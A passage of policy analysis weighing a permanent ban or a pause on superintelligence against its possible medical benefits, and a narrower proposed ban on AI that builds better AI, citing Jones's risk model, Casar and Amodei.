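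A ban on superintelligence would also give up benefits that are far larger and less certain than those of emotion recognition at work. In Jones's model, longer lives justified much more extinction risk than faster growth alone did, so whether a permanent ban is right depends heavily on how likely superintelligence is to cure diseases that weaker AI cannot. A pause gives up less because Congress can still allow development later, but a pause needs a test for when development can resume.

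In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. People could still use existing models, and the ban would target the process most likely to make AI advance too fast to control. But AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, so the law would have to specify how much of that work a developer may give to a model.
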